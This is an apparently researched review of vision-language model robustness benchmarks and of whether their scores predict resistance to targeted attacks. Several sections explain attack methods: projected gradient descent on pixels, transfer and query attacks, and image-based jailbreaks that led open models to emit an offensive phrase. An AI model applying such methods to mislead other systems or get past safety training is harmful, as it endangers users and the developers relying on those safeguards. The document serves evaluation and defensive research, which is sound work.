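# Robustness benchmarks for vision-language models and whether their scores predict resistance to targeted attacks

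## How vision-language models are tested and attacked

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can describe a photograph, read a chart or answer a question about a medical scan, and developers have built such models into driving software, diagnostic tools and document processing. In practice, the images are often blurred, dark, compressed or badly cropped, and sometimes someone has altered them on purpose. Robustness is the degree to which a model still answers correctly when given such images. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks reduce the results to a single robustness score.

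An attacker usually wants a specific output rather than just a lower score. For example, a fraudster who alters a picture of a cheque wants the model to read a particular sum. Whether a model with a good general score would also resist such an attack is an empirical question that can be answered only once "robustness", "attack" and "predict" are precisely defined.

### From pixels to words

Most current vision-language models chain three parts: an image encoder, a connecting layer and a language model. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making these models more efficient, describes how they process an image. The image enters as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values, and the image encoder turns this grid into a list of feature vectors. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions, is the best-known encoder. The connecting layer then converts the vectors into "visual tokens",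 which have the same format as the vectors the language model uses for pieces of words. According to *LatentLens* (2026), this layer is usually a single linear map, a small neural network or an attention module.

The language model receives the visual tokens together with the tokens of the user's question and generates its answer one token at a time, each depending on the image, the question and the answer so far. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes this as ordinary language modelling in which some of the input tokens come from an image; the model produces only text.

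The language model gets information about the picture only through the encoder's vectors. If someone changes a picture of a tank until its vectors resemble those of an ambulance, the language model will write fluent, sensible sentences about an ambulance. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) illustrates its attack with this pair.

An image also gives an attacker an almost continuous input, because pixel values can change in very small steps. Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot adjust a prompt gradually and has to search by substitution. A 224 by 224 pixel image holds 150,528 colour values, and an attacker who has the model's weights can compute whether raising each one slightly makes the desired answer more likely. The attacker moves all the values a small step in the helpful direction, trims any change that exceeds the permitted size, and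 repeats. This procedure is called projected gradient descent and is the standard tool of the field.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared text and image attacks that tried to make open chat models produce a particular offensive phrase. They tested two text attacks that could change up to 30 tokens, and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time against Vicuna, a model tuned to avoid such output. Their image attack succeeded in every case on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, all small open vision-language models of that year. The comparison somewhat favors the image attack, because the researchers set no effective limit on the size of the change and started from random noise, not photographs. Even so, the attack needed only small changes. The average distance between the original and altered images was 0.86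 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the other models, although all of them have broadly similar designs.

### What the models have to answer

To test robustness, researchers usually reuse the questions from an existing capability benchmark, alter its images and score the model again. The score on the unaltered images is the model's clean accuracy.

Two of these underlying benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. MMBench covers perception and general reasoning about pictures, while MMMU-Pro has professional-level questions from 30 subjects, with ten options per question. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine recent open models on samples of both and reported accuracies on clean images of 85 to 91% for MMBench and 31 to 42% for MMMU-Pro. Removing the images lowered accuracy by 44 to 51 percentage points on MMBench but only 7 to 17 on MMMU-Pro. The models evidently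 get many of their correct MMMU-Pro answers from the text, so damaging the images can lower accuracy less on that test.

Other robustness tests use free-form question answering or captioning, where the model describes a picture in a sentence. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual datasets, including VQA-v2 for questions about everyday scenes, ScienceQA for science questions, and MS-COCO for captions. A model's measured robustness can depend on the task. The survey summarises experiments by Cui and colleagues in which adversarial perturbations badly degraded classification and captioning but only slightly harmed question answering. This may be because a change that spoils the overall description of a scene can leave intact the detail needed to answer a question.

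### Four things called robustness

Corruption robustness is a model's ability to handle ordinary image damage, such as noise, blur, fog, or heavy compression, that is not tailored to the model under test. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern for measuring this robustness with ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially damaged photographs.

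An unusual natural image is undamaged but differs from the model's training data. It might show a drawing of a dog where the training data had photographs, or a chair lying on its side. Saxena and colleagues separate the test sets for such images from tests of corruption. These test sets are ImageNet-R, for changes of style, and ObjectNet, for odd viewpoints and backgrounds.

Adversarial robustness is resistance to perturbations found by search or optimisation to make a model err. These perturbations are often too small for a person to notice. A random change of the same size would usually do nothing, because the harm comes from how the perturbation is fitted to the model.

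Tests of resistance to forbidden output measure whether an image can lead a model to produce text that its developer trained it to refuse. Jiang and colleagues treat these attacks, known as jailbreaks, as a separate class. The image can carry an optimised perturbation, as in the experiments with offensive phrases, or a written harmful instruction, which needs no optimisation. Someone has to decide whether a reply counts as harmful, whereas a multiple-choice answer can be compared with the right one. Carlini and colleagues searched each output for the offensive phrase, so they counted as a success one reply in which Vicuna swore, said it was joking and went on politely.

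The literature does not distinguish among the four. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that many authors used "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" interchangeably, and in 2025 Jiang and colleagues still found no consensus on what adversarial robustness means for models that combine images and text. Readers therefore have to check which of the four a robustness score covers.

### What the attacker knows, may change and wants

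Any figure for adversarial robustness depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, extended the scheme from image classifiers to models that answer in text.

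Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker has only an ordinary user's access. The US standards institute NIST (2025) places a range of "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but lacks the weights.

An attacker without access to a model's gradients has two main options. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the image on open surrogate models and then submits it to the target. Success depends heavily on how similar the surrogates are to the target. Many vision-language models use CLIP or a close relative as their encoder, so a public encoder is a natural surrogate for a closed model. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many slightly different versions of an image and estimates a gradient from how close each answer comes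 to the goal. Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods.

A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack within the same limits, since extra knowledge never hurts an attacker. Resistance to black-box attacks does not guarantee resistance to white-box ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend in their 2019 guide that defenders assume an adaptive attacker, one who knows how the defence works.

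The perturbation budget is the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. The most common form caps the change to each colour value separately. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower every value in the image by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Real attackers don't have to stay within such a budget and can, for example, paste a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness within this kind of budget does not imply robustness in more realistic settings, but they defend the convention because a model that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail in those settings too.

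The attacker's goal matters most for whether benchmark scores predict resistance to targeted attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an untargeted attack as one that makes a classifier $C$ give the altered image $x^{adv}$ any label other than the right one, $y$, so that $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$. It defines a targeted attack as one that makes the classifier give a label $y^*$ that the attacker chose beforehand, so that $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$. For a model that answers in free text, Zhao and colleagues replace the label with a chosen sentence and measure how closely the reply matches it.

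Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones. On a question with ten options, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any of the nine wrong answers, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the one the attacker chose. A perturbation that makes the model guess at random therefore succeeds 90% of the time as an untargeted attack and 10% of the time as a targeted one. If the chosen answer is wrong, every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so for an attacker who searches perfectly, the untargeted success rate is at least as high as the targeted rate under the same conditions. The size of the gap can only be determined by experiment.

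From here on, "targeted" means aimed at a chosen output. In NIST's taxonomy, however, "targeted poisoning" means corrupting the training data so that the model fails on a few chosen samples, and some papers call any attack on a given model targeted. Much of the evidence on vision-language models concerns untargeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues reviewed earlier work on question answering and captioning and found that most of it assumed either white-box access or untargeted goals. The basic definition of an adversarial attack in the survey by Jiang and colleagues is also untargeted, since it requires only that the model's output change.

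Studies also count successful attacks differently. Carlini and colleagues note that many count an attack as successful only if the model answered correctly before it, while others do not. If a model is right on 60 of 100 clean images and still right on 30 after the attack, counting all errors gives a success rate of 70%, while counting only errors on the 60 images it first got right gives 50%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, advises against directly comparing attack success rates across different threat models or goals.

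### Average case and worst case

Corruption tests and adversarial tests differ in more than the kind of change they make to the image. They compute different quantities. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the two next to each other, here in slightly simplified notation:

$$A_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x))=y)\big]\qquad\qquad A_{\text{worst}}=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

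Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct answer, and $\mathbb{P}$ is the share of images the model answers correctly. On the left, $C$ is a set of corruptions. The tester applies each corruption $c$, records the accuracy and averages the results. On the right, $\delta$ is a perturbation and $b$ is the budget. The tester looks for the $\delta$ within that budget that lowers accuracy the most.

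Read literally, the formula on the right applies the same $\delta$ to every image. Most attacks tailor the perturbation to the image, so Carlini and colleagues put the search inside the average in their definition, finding the worst change for each image and then averaging over images. This is a harsher test. If there are two images and two permitted perturbations, and each perturbation fools the model on a different image, the worst accuracy is 50% with a single shared perturbation and zero with a separate choice for each image.

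A few hundred or a thousand random samples are enough to estimate average accuracy, but random sampling can easily miss the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. In practice, testers run the best attack available and report the accuracy that remains. That figure is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy and may be far too high, because a better attack could lower it. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues built text problems that they knew had a successful prompt, and the stronger of two leading attacks found one in only 11% of cases.

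$A_{\text{worst}}$ can exceed $A_{\text{avg}}$ because the two cover different sets of changes. Fog or strong blur shifts many pixels by far more than 8/255, while an optimised perturbation may resemble no corruption on the list. If both covered the same set, $A_{\text{worst}}$ could never be higher than $A_{\text{avg}}$. Here neither number bounds the other, so any link between them has to come from the models themselves.

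The attacker's chosen answer, $y^*$, is also absent from both formulas. Both count only right answers, so a model's score would be the same whether it lost 30 points of accuracy by giving vague, harmless answers or by repeating the attacker's sentence.

### What it means for one score to predict another

Results on two tests can be related in three ways. The order of models can be the same on both, which is what a buyer choosing between models needs. The level can be predictable, so that a score of 80 on one test allows a good estimate of the score on the other. Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy needs this. Finally, improvements can carry over, so that raising a model's score on one test also raises its score on the other. A developer who trains against a benchmark, hoping to make a model harder to attack, relies on this third relationship.

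Models' scores can fall on a new test without much change in their ranking. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares image classifiers' scores on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with their scores on newly collected test sets. On one of the new sets, each of the top twelve models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points when allowed five guesses per image, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

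The usual measure of agreement in order is Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$ (rho). Rank the models on each test, take for each model the difference $d$ between its two ranks, and compute, when there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders and around 0 when the orders have nothing to do with each other. For the twelve classifiers it comes to 0.97. The following table works through five invented models.

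| Model | Robustness score | Rank | Accuracy under attack | Rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 1 | 20 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 78 | 2 | 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 75 | 3 | 12 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 70 | 4 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 64 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Even the best model under attack gets more than two thirds of its answers wrong, so a high $\rho$ does not show that the models resist attacks. The figure is also unreliable with so few models. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, eight give 0.8 or more, so two unrelated tests would give a $\rho$ this high about one time in fifteen. If model A had scored 2 under attack instead of 20, it would have ranked last and $\rho$ would have been −0.1.

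*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides reference points for judging whether a correlation between benchmarks is high. Scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. Capability benchmarks for language models correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the researchers treat anything below 0.4 as low. They also compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score and found that many rank models in much the same order as that score. Two robustness tests may therefore correlate highly only because more capable models do better on both.

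In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often correlate weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject.

Predictive validity is how well a score on one test forecasts the result of another that matters more. Zhu (2026) shows one way to measure it in *One Capability or Many?*. Using 96 language model configurations with complete results on twelve benchmarks, Zhu withheld one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The four benchmarks of economically useful work did not form a separate group in a statistical analysis of the correlations. Even so, linear methods predicted them slightly better from several underlying factors than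 from a single general index, though the single index did better with other prediction methods. Whether two tests measure the same thing is therefore a separate question from whether one forecasts the other, and the answers can differ.

Zhu also found that a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Because newer models tend to do better on everything, scores on two tests can correlate strongly across models of different ages even if improving a given model on one test wouldn't improve it on the other. Learning whether a change carries over requires altering one model and measuring both scores before and after. The scores may even move in opposite directions. For example, NIST notes that training against adversarial examples, one of the most promising defences, tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

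## A benchmark of ordinary image damage: VLM-RobustBench

Most tests of ordinary image damage follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built for image classifiers. They damaged the photographs in ImageNet's validation set in 15 ways from four families: noise, blur, weather, and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged versions of the set. Developers may not train their models on these types of damage, because the test is meant to measure how well a model performs on damage that was not in its training data.

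Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so the raw error rates for different corruptions are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier that serves as a fixed reference. For model $f$ and corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

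The mean of the 15 values, in percent, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A model can lower its mCE by becoming more accurate on everything. ResNet-50, a later classifier, has a clean error rate of 23.9%, 45% lower than AlexNet's 43.5%, but its mCE of 76.7 is only 23% lower. To separate robustness from accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative version, which subtracts the clean error from every term in the numerator and denominator. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error from 40% to 80% and a newer model's from 10% to 56%. The newer model's corruption error is 70, clearly better than AlexNet's, but its relative corruption error is 46/40, or 115, which is worse. In the actual results, mCE likewise improved from AlexNet to ResNet while relative mCE got slightly worse. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking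 Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), attributed the gains in robustness mostly to gains in accuracy.

### 133 ways to alter a picture

VLM-RobustBench, which Saxena and colleagues released in March 2026, carries the method over to vision-language models. It has 49 kinds of alteration. Forty-two of them come in low, mid and high severity, and seven, such as flipping the picture or inverting its colours, have only one setting. That makes 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings. The list covers the families of ImageNet-C and adds rotation, shearing, resizing, blocked-out areas, watermarks, borders and overlaid text. (The text counts here as clutter, although an attacker can also use printed words to mislead a model.)

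VLM-RobustBench limits computation by using 20% samples of the two underlying tests, 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. Each model answers every question 135 times: once with the clean image, once with no image and once in each of the 133 settings. It gets the same prompt each time and is told to answer with a single letter. The 11 open models have 4 to 30 billion parameters and come from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results cover nine of them. The paper separately reports results for the other two, "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL that write out their reasoning before they answer. In a later conference version, Saxena and colleagues extended the test to 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reported the same headline numbers.

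At low severity, between 64% and 91% of the 42 graded alterations, depending on the model, lower the MMBench score by at most one percentage point. A few lower it far more, as these average losses for two of the model families show.

| Loss on MMBench, points | Qwen3-VL: low | mid | high | InternVL3.5: low | mid | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
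| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise (grain) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Upsampling enlarges the picture by interpolating new pixels, and elastic distortion stretches and squeezes small regions of it. At high severity, upsampling lowered every model's MMBench score by 26 to 34 points, more than any other alteration did. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded alterations caused at their highest setting, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1.

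Some of these losses may not reflect a weakness in the model, because the benchmark keeps the original answer key for every altered image. If a question asks what is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the right answer, and a model that reads it correctly is marked wrong. No model can see the colour of a car in a grayscale photograph. Horizontal flips lower scores by 6.9 points and grayscale by 3.2, but the paper does not separate out the questions for which the altered image no longer supports the original answer.

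### Visible severity and difficulty

Saxena and colleagues stress that how bad an image looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Mild glass blur, which imitates a frosted window, costs 8.1 points on MMBench on average, while darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness costs 1.6. (A breakdown by family in the same paper gives 4.0 points for the Qwen models under that darkening, so the exact figure is doubtful. Even 4.0 is well below the 7.0 points that the same models lose to mild glass blur.)

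The comparison is between different types of damage, and the labels "low" and "high" have no common unit across types because VLM-RobustBench sets the parameters separately for each one. Within a single type, severity predicts difficulty much better, at least on MMBench, where the rank correlation between severity and loss averages 0.71 and the loss never shrinks as the damage gets worse in 70% of cases. On MMMU-Pro the correlation is only 0.34, and the loss shrinks at some point in 56% of cases. Many of those reversals may be noise, since the count includes even the smallest ones. If three unequal losses came out in random order, five sequences in six would contain a reversal.

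Glass blur is an exception, because for both families in the table the loss gets smaller as the blur gets stronger. Only the width of the blur varies. The small displacements of pixels may cause most of the harm, and heavier smoothing may hide them, but the paper doesn't test this.

Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that the broader pattern comes from how image encoders work. Most encoders cut the picture into square patches, and displaced pixels or interpolation would change what each patch contains, whereas a change of brightness leaves the shapes intact. Their conclusion that models tolerate noise and compression but not spatial changes also depends on how strong the noise is. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), ImageNet-C-style noise at the highest of five levels lowered the MMBench score of Qwen2.5-VL, an older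 Qwen model, from 83.1% to 54.7%. Blur lowered it to 60.2% and weather to 69.1%, so noise was the most harmful family in that test. The strongest Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench has a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range, and a harsher top setting could well have led to a different conclusion about noise.

### From accuracy to a score

VLM-RobustBench reports several summary numbers, all of them built from accuracies. The accuracy drop for alteration $k$ at severity $s$ is

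$$\Delta_{k,s}=\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{k,s}$$

The worst-case drop is the largest of the 133 values, $\max_{k,s}\Delta_{k,s}$. The severe-failure rate is the share of the 133 settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy ($\Delta_{k,s}>0.1\,\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}$). InternVL3.5-4B does so in 13 settings on MMBench, so its rate is 9.8%. Because the threshold scales with clean accuracy, a failure counts as severe above a loss of 9 points for a model at 90%, but above only 3.3 points for a model at 33%. Gemma-3-12B therefore has a severe-failure rate of 27.1% on MMMU-Pro, although it never loses more than 9.9 points there.

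Visual gain measures how much a model benefits from seeing the picture at all:

$$VG=\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}$$

Dividing a drop by the visual gain gives the relative corruption error, the share of that benefit which the damage destroys:

$$RCE_{k,s}=\frac{\Delta_{k,s}}{VG}\times100\%$$

At 100%, the model does no better with the damaged picture than with no picture. This measure differs from ImageNet-C's similarly named relative error, which compares a model's drop in accuracy with AlexNet's. The mRCE is the mean over all 133 settings.

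The benchmark also computes mCE as ImageNet-C does, averaging over the 49 kinds of alteration. ImageNet-C uses AlexNet as the reference model, while VLM-RobustBench uses the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each test, which is Gemma-3-12B for MMBench and Molmo2-8B for MMMU-Pro.

Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the smaller models, shows how the numbers fit together.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
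|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 88.4 | 31.5 |
| Accuracy without images | 40.2 | 24.4 |
| Visual gain | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| Worst-case drop | 26.3 (upsampling) | 7.4 (elastic distortion) |
| RCE in that setting | 26.3 / 48.2 = 55% | 7.4 / 7.1 = 104% |
| mRCE | 3.9% | −6.8% |
| mCE | 77.5 | 98.9 |

Upsampling lowers the model's score on MMBench by 26 points, but the model keeps nearly half the benefit of having the picture. On MMMU-Pro, a loss of 7 points is enough to put the score slightly below what the model gets with no picture. VLM-RobustBench calls such settings "truly adversarial", but they are not adversarial perturbations in the usual sense, because nobody searched for them to target the model.

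### How the metric changes the verdict

Qwen3-VL-4B is the most robust of the nine models on MMMU-Pro by mRCE, but it ranks sixth by mCE. Its mRCE of −6.8% means it did slightly better on damaged pictures than on clean ones, while its mCE of 98.9 is barely better than the reference model's 100. The rankings differ because the model gets little information from the pictures to begin with, so damaging them has little effect on its accuracy, but it still answers more than two thirds of the questions incorrectly.

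A slightly unlucky set of answers on the clean images would produce the negative mRCE, so it should not be taken as evidence that damage helps. Multiplying the mRCE of −6.8% by the visual gain of 7.1 points gives the average drop, which is about −0.5 points, meaning the model scored about half a point higher on the damaged images. All 133 drops are measured from the same clean score, so an error in that score shifts them all in the same direction.

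mRCE and mCE give similar rankings of the nine models on MMBench, where the models depend on the pictures (rank correlation 0.87), but almost unrelated rankings on MMMU-Pro (−0.18). On MMMU-Pro, the best model is InternVL3.5-14B by mCE but Qwen3-VL-4B by mRCE.

The mCE ranking also closely follows clean accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 on both tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern in classifiers. A correlation between mCE and another robustness test could therefore reflect general capability, as with the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined.

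Averages also depend on which alterations are included. Ten of the 49 kinds change colour or tone, and many of these are harmless at most settings. Adding ten more harmless kinds would lower every model's average drop without making any model more robust. The worst-case drop avoids this problem, but it doesn't separate the models well on MMBench, where all nine lose the most on the same setting and their losses are within eight points of one another.

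### Sampling error, fixed seeds and guessable answers

The benchmark calls an alteration "benign" if it costs no more than one point. Whether samples of 869 and 532 questions can support such a fine line depends on how one compares the scores. If different questions were used for clean and damaged images, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points on MMBench and 2.9 on MMMU-Pro. In fact each model answers the same questions both times, and only the questions on which its result changes add uncertainty. With $F^+$ the share of questions that go from right to wrong, $F^-$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $N$ the number of questions, the standard error is

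$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{F^++F^--(F^+-F^-)^2}{N}}$$

At low severity the averages are 1.8% and 1.1% on MMBench, and 2.2% and 1.7% on MMMU-Pro. The standard errors are about 0.6 and 0.9 points. If an alteration has a measured loss of 0.8 points on MMMU-Pro, the true loss could easily be zero or two points, so whether it counts as benign for one model is partly chance. The large effects are too big to be explained by chance. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the 7.0-point loss to mild glass blur has a standard error of about one point.

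The MMMU-Pro sample may be smaller than the stated 532 questions. Every accuracy and single-setting drop that the paper lists for an individual model on that test is, within rounding, a multiple of 1/324, which suggests that the scores come from 324 questions. If so, the standard error at low severity is about 1.1 points, which is larger than the benign threshold.

Many alterations involve chance, such as where the noise falls or which part of the picture a grey block covers. The researchers fixed the random seed for each image, so all models see the same damage and anyone can repeat the test. They conclude that reversals in the order of severity "reflect true model behavior rather than sampling variance". But a fixed seed gives only a single draw. A block that covers the sky under one seed may cover the object in question under another, and only repeated draws would show how much the scores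 vary.

The benchmark also fixes the wording of the question, and that wording seems to matter. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) tested paraphrases of the same questions under 78 image corruptions and found that longer wordings raised the probability several models assigned to the correct answer. VLM-RobustBench's short prompt may therefore make its models look somewhat more fragile than they would be in a conversation.

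Guessable answers are a bigger problem for the MMMU-Pro half of the benchmark, where the average visual gain is only 11.9 points. The original MMMU has the same weakness. In tests by Parikh and colleagues, one version of LLaVA, a widely used open model, scored 36.1% on undamaged images and at least 33.6% under the strongest damage. A small drop on such a test can mean that the model resists damage or that it hardly uses the picture.

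On clean MMMU-Pro images, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B scores 50.0%, and the version that answers directly scores 35.2%. The thinking version's worst-case drop is 23.1 points, compared with 9.0 for the direct version. The direct version evidently lost less partly because it answered fewer questions correctly on the clean images.

### Bench-C: choosing the questions that separate models

*Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of this kind hide differences between models for two reasons. Every model gives the same answer to many of the questions no matter what happens to the picture, and accuracy records only whether an answer is right, not how sure the model was. The paper's benchmark, Bench-C, is meant to fix both problems.

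They began with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks and damaged the pictures with 19 corruption types at five severities. Three small vision-language models then answered all of them. For each question and corruption type, Sui and colleagues measured how much a model's answer wandered across the five severities. With $K$ options and $\pi_k$ the share of times the model chose option $k$, the inconsistency is

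$$G=\frac{1-\sum_k\pi_k^2}{1-1/K}$$

With four options, a model that always picks B scores 0, and one that picks B three times and C twice scores (1 − 0.52)/0.75 = 0.64. The researchers averaged these scores over models and corruption types, dropped questions that scored zero, and favoured questions that differed in content from those already chosen. They kept 849 questions, which make 80,655 damaged images.

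Choosing questions for their instability makes the test more sensitive, but it also makes the average loss a poor guide to how often a model would fail on ordinary pictures. Because small models selected the questions, the set may also favour questions on which weak models give unstable answers.

To capture confidence, Sui and colleagues propose the Robustness Alignment Score, or RAS. It uses two changes between the clean and the damaged image. $\Delta S$ is the change in uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $\Delta C$ is the change in calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence in its chosen answer and the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Writing $[x]_+$ for $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise,

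$$RAS=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

The second term penalises a model that becomes more certain as its calibration gets worse, and the third penalises one that becomes less certain even as its calibration improves. For example, a model might answer a four-option question correctly with 90% confidence before the image is damaged. If it then switches to a wrong answer with 95% confidence, and the remaining probability is spread evenly, the RAS is about −0.96. If it switches with 50% confidence, the RAS is −0.40. Both errors lower accuracy equally, but a user who can see the model's confidence would be warned only in the second case.

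RAS ranked the 13 models almost the same way as the change in accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between the two. Sui and colleagues nevertheless describe the measures as "not highly consistent" and point to Falcon2-VLM and mPLUG-Owl3, which swap places near the top. RAS is more useful for individual cases. In 28 combinations of a model and a mild corruption, accuracy rose slightly, but the average RAS was negative in all 28. Under light spatter, for example, Idefics3 got 25 questions right that it had previously got wrong and 19 wrong that it had previously got right, so 44 results changed for a net gain of six.

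The relation between accuracy and robustness is also reversed on Bench-C, where the more accurate models lose more accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest clean accuracy, 66.7%, and loses 11.5 points, while Emu3-Chat has the lowest, 35.2%, and loses 4.1. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and the size of the loss is 0.86. Sui and colleagues suggest that stronger models rely on fine detail that blur destroys. A simpler explanation is that a weak model has fewer right answers to lose. Even after its larger loss, Qwen2.5-VL answers about 55% of the questions correctly, compared with about 31% for Emu3-Chat.

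Other studies find no firm relation between accuracy and robustness in either direction. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions on which the two were only weakly correlated. *BRUCE* (2026), a test with scientific images, found that good results on clean images do not always carry over to damaged ones. Much of this disagreement comes from how robustness is calculated. Accurate models look robust when scored by their errors on damaged images, as in mCE, but can look fragile when scored by how many points of accuracy they lose.

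### Damage without an attacker

Saxena and colleagues study image damage that arises when no adaptive attacker is present. They call adversarial robustness crucial for security and describe their own work as complementary to it, but they do not claim that their scores predict resistance to attacks. Some other benchmarks, such as B-AVIBench, test the same models against both ordinary damage and attacks.

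The worst-case drop comes from the most damaging of 133 ready-made settings, with that one setting applied to all the questions. This is weaker than an adversarial test, because an attacker could pick a different setting for each picture or search for a change that is not on the list. The published scores also don't show which wrong answers a model gave, which someone planning a targeted attack would want to know.

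An early result from Hendrycks and Dietterich shows that a model can be robust to ordinary image changes without being robust to targeted attacks. Alongside ImageNet-C, they built ImageNet-P, which measures how often a classifier's answer changes across a series of slightly altered versions of a photograph. Adversarial Logit Pairing, a training method meant to defend against adversarial perturbations, made classifiers substantially more stable on this test, although attackers had already found a way around the defense.

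## Benchmarks that cover many qualities at once: VHELM, MultiTrust and REVAL

VLM-RobustBench and Bench-C each examine one quality closely. Broader benchmarks score robustness along with truthfulness, fairness, privacy and other qualities to give an overall picture of a model. *VHELM* (2024), from Stanford University and partners, extends Stanford's HELM evaluation of language models to models that take images. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests "trustworthiness". *REVAL* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is larger still and covers "reliability" and "values".

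| | VHELM | MultiTrust | REVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities | 9: perception, knowledge, reasoning, bias, fairness, multilinguality, robustness, toxicity, safety | 5: truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness, privacy | 11 topics, three of them on robustness |
| Models | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Size | 21 datasets, at most 1,000 items per test | 32 tasks, about 23,000 image-text pairs | 144,411 items |
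| Robustness tests | typing errors, sketches, unusual pictures, misleading questions | artistic and sensor images, unusual and adversarial text, precomputed adversarial images | ordinary damage, misleading words in the picture, precomputed adversarial images |
| Attack optimised against each scored model | no | no | no |
| Judging | exact match, a grading model, a toxicity classifier | keyword rules, GPT-4, classifiers | a separate measure for each topic |
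| Summary | mean win rate | average of tasks within each sub-aspect | average of the 11 topics |

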